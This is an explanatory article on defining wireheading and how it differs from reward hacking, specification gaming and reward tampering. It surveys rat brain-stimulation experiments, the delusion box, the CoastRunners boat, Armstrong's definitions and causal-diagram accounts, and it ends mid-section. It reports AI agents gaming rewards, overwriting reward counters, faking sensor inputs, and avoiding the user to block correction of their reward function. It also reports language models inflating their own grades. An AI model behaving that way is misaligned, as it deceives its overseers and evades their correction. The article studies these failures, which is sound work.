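# Defining wireheading: how it differs from reward hacking and specification gaming

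## Where the word comes from and what the related terms share

Wireheading is a term from artificial intelligence (AI) research for when a machine gets its reward directly instead of doing the work its designers meant the reward to encourage. Many AI systems learn from a reward, a number that goes up when they do well, but there are many ways to raise that number without doing well. For example, a boat-racing program can collect points without racing, and a program with access to its own memory can write a higher score there. Researchers have several names for such failures, including reward hacking, specification gaming and reward tampering, and they draw the lines between these terms in different places. Which of these failures are wireheading, and would the answer change anything for the people who build these systems?

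### Rats with wires

The word goes back to experiments on rats at McGill University in the early 1950s. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that a small electric current to certain parts of a rat's brain works as a reward. James Olds found the effect by accident. In his own account, quoted in Thompson (1999), *James Olds*, he was aiming at a different region and one electrode missed. That rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received the current. Olds then starved it for a day and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms and the current halfway down one of them. The rat stopped at the halfway point and never reached the food. When the experimenters let a rat press a lever to stimulate its own brain, it pressed about once every five seconds.

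Olds's account of the first animals reports no deaths. When he switched the current off, the rat tried the lever about seven more times and went to sleep. Retellings usually add that the rats pressed until they died, and AISafety.info's *What is wireheading* says some died of hunger or thirst. The rats' preference for the current is not in doubt, though. *Dopamine and Beyond* (2022), a review of later work on brain stimulation, describes rats that pursue the current ahead of food and water.

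The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction. Larry Niven's 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* opens with a man who has apparently starved to death with a current running into the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven usually gets the credit for the word, but a reader who checked the text for the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* found only "current addiction" in that story, and found "wirehead" in one from 1973. AI researchers then applied the word to machines. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy (2014) defined wireheading as triggering the reward system directly instead of acting on the world. He extended it to counterfeit money and cheating in exams, so the word was already used loosely before anyone tried to define it precisely for machines.

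### How a reward steers a machine

In reinforcement learning, a learner called an agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, the training algorithm makes the agent more likely to do whatever brought high rewards. The reward function is the rule that turns information about the world into that number. It can be a few lines of code or a trained model, and sometimes a human supervisor gives the reward by hand. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing the next action based on what the agent has seen so far.

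The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions an agent can take, the probability of reaching each state after a given action in a given state, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Real agents seldom see the state directly. A cleaning robot gets a camera image of part of an office and has to infer from it whether the office is clean. Such a process is called partially observable, and in practice the reward often has to be based on observations too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set out a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, described a problem with this: a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes.

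The number of messes in view is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once somebody optimises it hard. Amodei and colleagues give the example of bleach consumption, which looks like a fair measure of cleaning because a robot that cleans a lot uses a lot of bleach. Once bleach consumption becomes the robot's reward, the robot pours the bleach down the drain.

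It helps to keep two quantities apart. The intended reward is what the agent would score if somebody judged its real performance as the designer wished. The observed reward is what it in fact receives. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, built this gap into the Markov decision process. (They call the intended reward the "true" reward.) To each state s they attach a corruption function C, which takes the true reward in that state and returns the observed one:

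observed reward(s) = C(s, true reward(s))

In most states C changes nothing. But suppose a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that C returns the maximum there whatever the true reward is. The robot only ever receives the left-hand side of the equation. Everitt and colleagues proved that if every kind of corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case shortfall in true reward is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each possible world with another in which good states are bad and bad states are good, but corruption makes the observed rewards the same in both. The robot therefore can't tell whether the faulty reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

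### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) made the first careful attempt to recreate the rats' situation for a machine in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each action has two parts, one that acts on the world as usual and one that is a small program for the box to run. The program can alter the world's output in any way before the agent receives it. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

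A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so the box can rewrite it. Let rewards run from 0 to 1. Let p be the agent's confidence that its surroundings contain such a box, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to output 1 forever is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r + (1 − p), which assumes the agent earns the maximum reward if there is no box. Using the box is the better choice once p is greater than 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects to average 0.5 without using the box will use it once it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists, and perhaps sooner.

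Ring and Orseau consider three other idealised agents with access to the same box. The first has a goal that counts as met when a certain pattern appears in its observations, so it uses the box to display that pattern. The second is scored on predicting its next observation, so it uses the box to produce observations that are easy to predict. Only the third, which is scored on gaining knowledge of its environment, has no lasting use for the box, because the box hides the environment from it.

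Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, called the box a precise analogy to the rats, but only for agents that learn from a reward. Such an agent raises its reward by programming the box, just as the rat does by pushing a bar. An agent without a reward signal has nothing that corresponds to the current, so the match can't be exact, although Hibbard thought the box was still the natural way to extend the idea. He also thought such agents could avoid the problem, because an agent whose goals refer to its model of the world, and not to its raw observations, gains nothing toward its goals by fooling its own senses.

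The analogy is good, but it leaves a question open. Olds and Milner installed the wire and the lever, and the rat only used them, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent writes the program that falsifies its reward. It isn't obvious from the rat experiments whether wireheading requires an agent to interfere with its reward machinery, or whether using a mechanism that somebody else provided is enough.

### A boat and a counter

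The best-known real case of an agent earning reward without doing the intended task comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

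The game was working normally. The targets gave what DeepMind (2020) calls a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best, and here the best policy for scoring points was no longer a policy for winning. OpenAI concluded more generally that designers often end up using "imperfect but easily measured proxies" because they can't capture exactly what they want.

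At the other end is a program that overwrites its own reward counter. Suppose an agent's score is stored in a memory cell and the agent learns to write to that cell. It sets the cell to the maximum, and from then on the score no longer depends on anything else it does. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) modelled a similar case, in which an agent sets its reward sensor to always report 1.

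This is mostly a thought experiment, but something close to it happened in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko revised its own rules of thumb and rated each one by how often it contributed to a good result. Yampolskiy recounts that one rule only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. It reached a very high rating without contributing anything.

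The boat and the counter are the same in terms of intended and observed reward, though they look very different and most people would call only the counter wireheading. The circling boat collects points but makes no progress in the race, and the overwritten counter reads full while the task remains undone. Everitt and colleagues discuss the boat race alongside a hijacked reward channel for this reason, and the same corruption function describes both. A definition of wireheading based on the gap between the two rewards will therefore include the boat. Excluding it requires some further feature.

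### Wireheading as one form of reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues offered such a feature in 2016. They used "reward hacking" as the broad term for any easy solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts the designer's intent, and described it as "a generalization of the wireheading problem". They then listed ways it can arise, including two discussed above, goals that the agent can only partly observe and proxies that fail under pressure. In addition, complicated systems have more bugs to exploit, learned reward functions can give abnormally high values to some inputs, and feedback loops can amplify one component of an objective until it outweighs the rest.

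"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" puts wireheading last in its list of sources of reward hacking, under the heading of embedding. Even an abstract reward, like the score in a board game, has to be held in a physical device such as a sensor or a set of transistors. An agent with a broad enough range of actions could tamper with that hardware and assign itself reward "by fiat". The paper describes this as particularly worrying when a human is part of the reward process, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

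This usage made wireheading a part of reward hacking, whereas some earlier writers had treated the two as synonyms. It left some cases unsettled, such as the robot that closes its eyes, which the paper puts under partly observed goals rather than wireheading. Closing one's eyes is a crude form of Ring and Orseau's delusion box, and the paper cites their work as a reference for wireheading.

Recent work on language models keeps the 2016 arrangement and has a similar difficulty. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define wireheading as the subset of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement itself. In their formal model, an ordinary action can affect the agent's observations only by changing the state of the world, while a wireheading action affects them directly. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B,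 to do a task and grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries was near 0.05. With an outside grader, reward and quality were both around 0.20.

The experiment shows the two rewards diverging in a real system, though the incentive did not cause all of the inflation. On summaries, self-grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward, and by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on it. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got about three-quarters of the answers right, so an agent can do a good part of the job while also taking unearned reward. Like the rats, the models did not break into anything. Africa and Ting gave them control of the grade, and training led them to inflate it.

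Researchers take three positions on cases like these. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, holds that behaviour counts as wireheading only relative to what somebody wanted the system to achieve. Tom Everitt and others who analyse agents with causal diagrams ask which part of the reward process the agent has changed, and they separate tampering with that process from gaming a flaw in the reward function. Others think the broad category matters more than any distinction within it. Support for this view comes from Victoria Krakovna's wide notion of specification gaming, the work of Joar Skalse and colleagues, and Rohin Shah, who doubts that a fix for wireheading alone would be much use.

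## Armstrong's view: wireheading depends on what was wanted

Stuart Armstrong thinks that looking more closely at what the agent did can't be enough to keep the circling boat out of the definition. In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019), he argued that "there is no natural category called 'wireheading'", and that an agent can only wirehead relative to a goal somebody wanted it to achieve.

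### The inspector and the button

The argument is a thought experiment with two versions. In the first, a team has built an AI and invites a person to help test it. The tester presses a button if the AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI's reward depends entirely on whether the tester presses it. The AI tricks the tester into pressing the button. This looks like a clear case of wireheading, because the team wanted good behaviour and the button was only a proxy for it.

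In the second version, the tester is a meddlesome government inspector whom the team wants to keep away from its research. A button press gets rid of the inspector, which is all the team wants. The AI runs the same software and plays the same trick. Armstrong says this is not wireheading, because the button press is now the real goal and the AI has reached it efficiently.

Even someone with the AI's full source code and a complete recording of its behaviour would therefore need to know what the button was for to tell whether the AI had wireheaded. Everitt and colleagues' corruption function gives the same result. The observed reward is identical in both versions, but the intended reward is low in the first and high in the second, so the observed and intended rewards differ only in the first.

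Whether the AI is wireheading also depends on whose goal is considered. Armstrong writes as one of the designers, but presumably the government sent its inspector to find out whether the AI was behaving well. Relative to the government's goal, the AI has defeated the test in the second version too.

One objection is that some acts seem to be wireheading regardless of what anyone wanted. A commenter called avturchin suggested that an agent wireheads when it modifies itself to reach its own reward function and sets it to the maximum, so that the outside world no longer affects it. Armstrong replied that this definition might work, but only if we also assume that people don't want the reward at its maximum. The reward function is part of the world, and people can want it to be in a particular state. For example, an engineer testing whether a program can reach its own reward counter may want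 to see the counter fill up.

Armstrong suspected that several other problems in AI safety depend on human goals in the same way, including value learning (having an AI work out what people want), low impact (having it avoid large side effects) and corrigibility (having it accept correction). The more he worked on them, the more convinced he became that none can be solved unless somebody specifies at least part of what people value. He didn't present this as a result, and the inspector example is too narrow to establish it.

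### A narrow measurement channel

Later the same year, Armstrong defined wireheading relative to a goal G, which may be implicit, in *Defining AI wireheading* (2019). An agent wireheads when it neglects G and "manipulates some narrow measurement channel that is intended to measure G", with the result that the channel no longer measures G. A measurement channel is any part of the world that is meant to measure the goal, such as a sensor, a wire or a person's verdict. It is narrow if it is much smaller than what it measures. A robot that replaces a broken sensor manipulates the channel but does not wirehead, because the channel works afterwards.

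Armstrong had earlier given a different kind of account in *Rigging is a form of wireheading* (2018). He described a bot that controls access to the secret part of an internet forum. The bot earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, which it checks by seeing whether they know a password. If it can only ask for the password, it learns a fact about each user. But if it can send any message, the best way to earn reward is to tell every user the password and then let them all in. A causal diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what, would then have an arrow from the bot's action to the fact it was supposed to learn, and Armstrong took that arrow as the sign of wireheading.

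In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong calls this approach "prescriptivist". Someone using it describes a specific situation, often with a causal diagram, and defines one violation of its assumptions as wireheading. Armstrong thought such definitions were correct as far as they went but missed cases outside the situations they described. His new definition asks whether it is useful to describe some feature of a situation as a narrow measurement channel, rather than specifying the channel in advance.

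### From the reward counter to the atmosphere

Armstrong applied the definition to an AI that controls the weather and earns reward for increasing air pressure. He described five things the AI could do that he considers clear cases of wireheading. It could rewrite its internal reward counter, tamper with the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what signal goes down the wire. It could also take control of all the world's barometers and set them to show high pressure, or leave the barometers alone and pump extra air into a small dome built around each one.

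The domes are the least obvious example. Every barometer gives the true pressure of the air around it, but the pressure inside a dome no longer reflects the pressure outside, so the readings no longer measure what they were meant to. An agent can therefore wirehead without touching an instrument or causing a false reading. Armstrong allows for this by counting the barometers' immediate surroundings as part of the channel.

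Finally, the AI could fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. This raises the pressure everywhere, and the barometers correctly measure the increase. The designers presumably wanted higher pressure so that people would enjoy better weather, so this is a failure of alignment, meaning that the AI's behaviour doesn't match what its designers wanted. But Armstrong doesn't think it is wireheading, because the AI has changed the whole atmosphere, which is as large as the thing it was supposed to change, and has not just manipulated a measurement.

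The definition also settles some cases that earlier usage left open. A cleaning robot that closes its eyes wireheads, because it has manipulated a narrow channel, its camera image. The definition doesn't depend on who provided the means, so the language models that Africa and Ting allowed to grade themselves also wireheaded when they inflated their grades.

### School tests and boat races

Armstrong then looked for failures of Goodhart's law that are not wireheading, and his main example is teaching to the test. A school that cares only about results drills its pupils in particular skills and has them memorise certain facts. This may narrow their education, but teachers would do much the same things anyway. Except in extreme cases, Armstrong says, the school has not gained control of a narrow measurement channel. (A school that altered the marks would have.)

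Armstrong says the CoastRunners boat that circled a lagoon to collect points was "probably not" wireheading. The game world is small, and the agent is supposed to go round and hit targets. It just found an unusual way to do so. He would be more inclined to call the same behaviour wireheading in a much richer game such as SimCity, where the player builds a city and balances tax revenue, population and amenities. The score in SimCity is meant to reflect all of these, so an agent that earns it by circling in one corner of the game is closer to controlling a narrow channel.

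Armstrong admits that these verdicts involve judgement, and not everyone shares them. An article in The Next Web (2021) compared the boat to the rats with electrodes and reported that some AI researchers use the term "wireheading" for what the two cases have in common.

### Anja's broader definition

The main rival definition that Armstrong discusses comes from Anja, who posted it on the forum LessWrong in 2012. Anja starts from the premise that agents have limited computing power and seldom calculate their true utility, a measure of how well an outcome serves their real goals. Instead, they use a substitute that is easier to calculate and usually rises and falls with true utility. Pleasure, for example, is a substitute for genetic fitness. True utility depends on the actual world, while the agent calculates the substitute from its own model of the world. Anja calls an agent wireheaded if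 it systematically exploits a discrepancy between the two, and says that it wireheads itself if it creates or seeks out such discrepancies.

This covers the rats, heroin users and an AI that resets its utility function to give the maximum. Anja wondered whether some ordinary human failings, such as self-serving bias, might also be a weak form of wireheading.

Armstrong thinks Anja's definition is too general, almost as general as calling every Goodhart's law failure wireheading. In his view, all wireheading is a case of Goodhart's law, because an agent that wireheads is always maximising a proxy instead of the intended objective. But some cases of Goodhart's law, such as teaching to the test, aren't wireheading. The carbon dioxide plan can also fit Anja's definition. If the AI's model of the world doesn't represent the composition of the air in enough detail to rule out air full of carbon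 dioxide, the plan scores well in the model and badly in reality, and the AI counts as wireheaded because of that missing detail.

Still, Anja's definition doesn't require anyone to judge how narrow a channel is. It also depends on a goal as much as Armstrong's does, because there is no discrepancy without a true utility. One commenter replied to Anja that the goal comes from different places in humans and machines. A human who wireheads satisfies one desire at the expense of others, while an AI does exactly what its program defines and falls short only of what its programmers intended. LessWrong's reference page *Wireheading* (2023) also makes the dependence on a goal explicit by applying the word, in its wider sense, to anything that produces "counterfeit utility" but "fails to realize what we value".

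### How narrow is narrow?

The weak point in Armstrong's definition is the word "narrow". He explains it as "much smaller" but gives no threshold, and he doesn't say whether size means volume, number of parts or something else. In the dome example, putting a small dome around each barometer is wireheading, but putting one dome around the whole planet and pumping it full of air is not, because that raises the pressure of the atmosphere as requested. If the small domes grow and merge, the first case gradually becomes the second. Armstrong himself concludes that there must be ambiguous cases in between, and he never expected a perfectly sharp definition.

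A commenter on *Defining AI wireheading* objected that a smooth range of domes doesn't imply a smooth range of AIs. An optimising AI picks the best plan for its goal, and a small change in the goal can abruptly change which plan is best. One simple goal leads to small domes and another leads to a planet-sized one. The commenter argued that no reasonably simple goal between them would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. If so, the ambiguous cases are possible in theory, but no AI is likely to produce them.

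The objection probably doesn't hold in general. Suppose a city has fifty barometers, and one medium-sized dome over the whole city costs less than fifty small ones. An AI with the simple goal of raising the readings cheaply will then build the medium-sized dome. The objection also doesn't help with CoastRunners and SimCity, which differ in how rich they are, because designers can make games of any richness in between.

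### Relative or arbitrary?

Gordon Seidoh Worley, another commenter, thought that Armstrong had not gone far enough. If wireheading is in the eye of the beholder, Worley wrote, then so is every failure of Goodhart's law, because the values one happens to judge by are not special. In Worley's example, taking heroin feels to an addict like getting what they want, and it looks like wireheading only to someone who applies another standard, such as evolutionary success. Worley concluded that wireheading exists only for people who think their values ultimately rest on something true.

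Armstrong mainly agreed, but added that addicts may at other moments prefer not to have heroin. He described himself as addicted to more minor things, like the news, and said he had done things that he knew before, during and after he didn't want to do. So the standard can come from the agent's own wishes, if it has them, rather than from an outside judge.

Worley is right that Goodhart's law depends on a goal, since a measure can only drift away from something it was meant to measure. The inspector example shows that the label depends on a goal too, but not that the label is arbitrary. Whether a road is a detour depends on where the driver is going, but once the destination is fixed, anyone can check the answer on a map. Similarly, once it is clear that the team wanted good behaviour, it is a fact that the AI got its reward by a trick instead, and someone with no interest in the outcome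 would reach the same conclusion.

Tom Everitt asked whether this was like the stance-dependency of agents and intelligence. Armstrong said that it was to some extent, and referred to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett held that treating something as an agent means taking a stance in which one predicts its behaviour from beliefs and desires. People are free to take the stance or not, but whether its predictions come true is an objective fact.

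In *Reward splintering for AI design* (2021), Armstrong argued that most labels, like "happiness", stand for a bundle of features that usually occur together, and that the best place to draw a label's boundaries depends on the subject. Nationality is a key concept in history but not in genetics, and the reverse is true of eye colour. "Wireheading" could likewise be a useful category for people who build reward systems, even if there is no natural category of that name.

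### Can an AI recognise wireheading?

Armstrong's later work was more concerned with how an AI could avoid wireheading than with how to define it. *Immobile AI makes a move* (Armstrong, 2021) proposed an experiment with an agent that starts fixed in one spot in a simulated world. The agent has a laser that can move objects, and it earns reward when it drags black cubes into the lower right corner of its view, so that another agent can collect them. It then gains the ability to walk around, but receives no further training on its reward. It could return to its old position and carry on as before, or it could turn its head so that a cube appears to move down and to the right. Both behaviours fit everything it learned about its reward while it was fixed in place.

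The plan was for the agent to come up with several candidate reward functions, including the wireheaded ones, and then choose the right one, perhaps after asking its programmers for more information. This fits the 2019 argument, because the agent can list the possible goals by itself but may need information from the people who set the task to choose between them.

Armstrong gave a reason for this in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), where he told Daniel Filan that the wireheaded interpretation is always the best explanation of the training data because it fits perfectly. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy and sad people, and receives higher rewards for the happy ones. The hypothesis that its designers want more videos of happy people fits every reward it has received. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reached a similar conclusion about an idealised agent in *Advanced Artificial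 Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). If people send the agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, it may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

Armstrong was still fairly optimistic. He thought an AI with a good model of the world should also find the hypothesis that what matters is real people, who are sometimes happy. This hypothesis fits the videos less well than the wireheaded one, but far better than hypotheses about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If designers can rule out the wireheaded hypothesis, the next best may be close to what they want, and they would not have to define happiness in full. He said he believed this strongly but had not proved it.

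Armstrong suggested to Filan that one could "try and give a syntactic definition of what wireheading consists of", which would presumably identify wireheading by its form, without reference to what anybody wanted. He listed this among several things to try, some of which he said might fail immediately. His inspector example suggests that no such definition can work in every case, since the two versions have the same form. One could still work for a particular system once its designers have decided what the button is for.

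## Causal definitions: which part of the reward process the agent changes

Other researchers diagram the process that produces the reward and ask which part of it the agent has changed. Most of them rarely use the word "wireheading". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides reward hacking into two kinds. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function that gives a high reward to something the designer didn't want. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward.

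This distinguishes the boat from the counter. The boat that circles the lagoon is gaming a badly chosen score, while the program that writes to its own memory is tampering with the score. Tom Everitt made the same distinction in a comment on *Defining AI wireheading*, where he said he had moved away from the term "wireheading". He thought a phrase like "reward function tampering" was clear even to someone who hadn't read a full definition. In his terms, Armstrong's definition described "tampering with goal measurement".

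Leike and colleagues illustrate gaming with agents that play Atari games for reward from a model trained on human feedback. When researchers froze that model and trained a new agent against it, the agent's score according to the model rose while its real game score collapsed. An agent might also tamper with the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the model uses, the code that runs it, or the machine register that holds the result. Their example of tampering is Super Mario World, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code, so an agent could in theory program itself a higher score. They considered such examples "somewhat contrived".

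### Gao's four types

Leo Gao's *Clarifying wireheading terminology* divides the same territory more finely and keeps the word "wireheading" for one small part of it.

| Type | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming, or reward hacking | Arranges the world so that the reward function gives a high value in a way its creators did not intend | The circling boat |
| Reward function input tampering | Makes the reward function receive the inputs it would get from a desirable world | Tampering with a sensor; virtual reality |
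| Reward function tampering | Changes the reward function | Meditation |
| Wireheading | Changes the reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm | Setting the reward register; drugs that mimic dopamine |

The boat is the standard example of gaming, and the other examples are Gao's. Gao uses "wireheading" much more narrowly than Armstrong does. Of the five ways Armstrong's weather AI could wirehead, Gao would count only rewriting the counter and tampering with its wire. Seizing the barometers and building domes around them are input tampering. Threatening the people who decide on the reward is probably closest to changing the reward function, since their judgement turns the state of the weather into a number.

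Gao's types also differ in when they can occur. Specification gaming can happen anywhere. Input tampering is possible only when the reward function has imperfect information about the world. The last two require an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it acts on and can therefore reach its own reward machinery. Gao adds that an agent gaming its specification still cares about the real world, though in the wrong way. The boat, for example, has to hit actual targets to score, while an agent that has set its reward register to the maximum no longer needs to hit them.

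One commenter preferred to use "wireheading" for everything except specification gaming, arguing that it all has the same cause. Suppose a cleaning robot loses reward whenever its camera sees rubbish. It can break the camera, edit the reward function or intercept the signal, and in each case it treats interference with the reward process as a real improvement. A robot that judged its plans by whether they would leave rubbish behind would reject all three. Another participant doubted that judging plans this way was enough, because a robot's values could still favour a future in which it had tampered with its rewards.

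### Rocks and diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed causal account. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. A diagram can therefore rule out a motive for tampering but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

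Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and don't want rocks there. Two numbers, called parameters, determine the agent's reward at each time step t:

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The intended reward parameters are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the grid initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. Each parameter has its own tile, and stepping on it switches the parameter between −1 and +1. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user sets both parameters to their intended values.

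The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that plans perfectly sets both parameters to +1 and pushes all three objects into the goal area, so its observed reward is 1 + 2 = 3 at each step. By the designers' standard, the same arrangement is worth 1 − 2 = −1.

Everitt and colleagues compare this agent with two others that use an idea from Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. At time k, such an agent simulates possible futures and scores them all with the reward function it has at time k. It maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future steps, where S_t is the state of the world at time t, rather than the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). The agent no longer has an incentive to switch a parameter to +1, because its present reward function scores those futures whatever happens to the parameter later.

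This creates a new difficulty because the agent's aims can change from one step to the next. It might push rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then push the rocks out again to make room for the diamond. One of the two designs takes into account that a changed reward function would change its later actions, so it avoids the user to protect its current function and collects rocks. The other plans as if its current function will guide all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or step on the parameter tiles, so the user corrects it and it collects the diamond.

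If each agent brings everything it wants into the goal area, the rewards per step come out as follows:

| Agent | What it does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, plans for changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignores changes | Accepts the correction and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

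The agent that protects its reward function does worst by the intended standard. Its behavior counts as tampering even though it never changes a parameter, because the designers assumed that the agent would not walk around the user.

The good result for the last agent depends on the assumption, for example, that the reward function has no direct effect on the world. If other agents could inspect the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The reward must also depend only on the state of the world, not on the parameters themselves.

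### What the designers intended

Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the reward function (RF) as influencing it by causing some of the "intended-RF conditions" to fail. The designers expect the implemented function to end up matching the intended one if these conditions hold. In the grid, the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't visit the parameter tiles.

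They admit that nobody can identify this kind of tampering in a standard Markov decision process. Such a model specifies the squares, the moves and the rewards, but not that two of the squares are the reward function or that the agent ought to meet the user, so someone has to add that information. If the designers had installed the parameter tiles as a menu to let the agent choose what to collect, the standard agent would follow the same path and receive the same rewards, but it would not be tampering.

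Much of what Armstrong argued with the government inspector example therefore still applies. The causal definition still depends on what the designers want, but once they have written down their conditions, an observer can check whether the agent broke one without having to judge how narrow a measurement channel is.

The two definitions can also conflict. In the grid's faulty starting position, rocks are worth +1 and diamonds −1. An agent that stepped once on each parameter tile would reverse both values and produce the reward function the designers wanted. This would count as tampering because it breaks a condition, but Armstrong would not call it wireheading, because the reward would then measure the right thing.

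Intentions matter again when the agent tampers with the inputs to its reward function. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it last saw in the goal area. Special tiles add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

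Everitt and colleagues count a change in the relationship between the world and the observation as this tampering only if the relationship changes "beyond its intended range of variation", because a robot changes it whenever it turns its head. They also point out that a camera with a picture in front of it still works as a camera and shows whatever is in front of it. The picture changes the relationship between the image and the features that the task makes relevant, such as where the diamonds are.

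The division between gaming and tampering isn't completely clear either. The same paper describes input tampering as a variety of gaming in which the agent feeds the reward function false inputs, while Leike and colleagues classify interference with observations as tampering. A self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived could reasonably go under either heading.

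### Can a diagram do without intentions?

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) offers a simpler rule. In its diagrams, the agent's actions should affect only the state of the world. An agent that acts on any other node is wireheading. The other nodes are the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the function that produces observations, the agent's beliefs, and the routine that updates those beliefs.

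Hibbard suggested that an agent with goals about its model of the world has nothing to gain by fooling its senses, but under a definition that includes beliefs, such an agent could still wirehead by changing those. Majha and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for believing the room is tidy. The robot gains nothing by closing its eyes if it updates its beliefs sensibly. But if it can edit its own memory, it can insert the belief that the room is tidy, or replace its updating routine with one that always reaches that conclusion.

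They tested four of the six kinds of wireheading in simulation. Their agents approximated AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and moved around grids 7 to 20 squares wide. An agent could earn reward from a dispenser or step on a blue tile that corrupted part of its reward process. In one version, the tile set the reward signal to about 10^16, the largest number the program could safely use. In the others, it rewrote the reward function, the observations, or the function that produces the observations. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently chose to wirehead.

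The experiments confirm that a reward maximiser will use such a tile if it can work out what the tile does, but they don't show that the definition can do without intentions. Walking onto the blue tile is an ordinary action on the state of the world. It counts as wireheading because the researchers drew an arrow from the action to the reward signal, but they could have described the tile as another feature of the world. Majha and colleagues call the boundary between the state and the observation "a difficult modeling choice".

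They also admit that their rule may count some desirable behaviour as wireheading. An agent might repair a reward function that its designers had specified badly, as in the example of stepping once on each parameter tile, though they find it hard to see why an agent would do this without a human involved. It is easier to imagine an agent improving the way it collects observations, because better information helps it reach its goals, and their rule counts that as wireheading too.

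Majha and colleagues define misalignment as a conflict between an agent's goals and its designers' goals, and conjecture that specification gaming is the only other kind. That seems too strong if misalignment includes any behaviour the designers didn't intend. Leike and colleagues describe a case where the reward function is right but the agent never learns to maximise it, perhaps because it explored too little or training stopped too early. Such an agent may behave badly without exploiting anything.

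### Cleaning the lens

Africa and Ting put their distinction between ordinary and wireheading actions into a formula. Let O(o | s′, a) be the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. An action is "task-focused" if

O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′)

Wireheading occurs when an agent tries to exploit the observation process by choosing an action that affects the observation in some way other than through the new state.

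A robot that earns reward for each piece of dirt it finds and removes might wipe its smeared lens. If "the state" means only the condition of the room, this action isn't task-focused, because it changes what the robot sees but not the room. It also increases the robot's reward. But wiping the lens makes the robot better at the job its designers gave it, and few people would call that wireheading.

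If we include the lens in the state, wiping it affects the observation by changing the state, so the wipe passes the test. Taping a picture of dirt to the lens passes for the same reason. In this model, the observation depends only on the current state and the latest action, so the lens has to be part of the state for either the wiping or the tape to have a lasting effect. The test therefore can't separate the two. Only the word "exploit" separates them, and deciding whether the robot has exploited its camera or just used it requires some idea of what the camera is for.

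A robotic gripper trained on human feedback raises the same problem. It learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. Africa and Ting treat this as reward hacking but not wireheading, which fits their formula because the gripper's position is part of the state. Under Gao's scheme, the behavior seems to count as input tampering, because the camera shows what it would show if the gripper had succeeded.

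### Why manipulation wins

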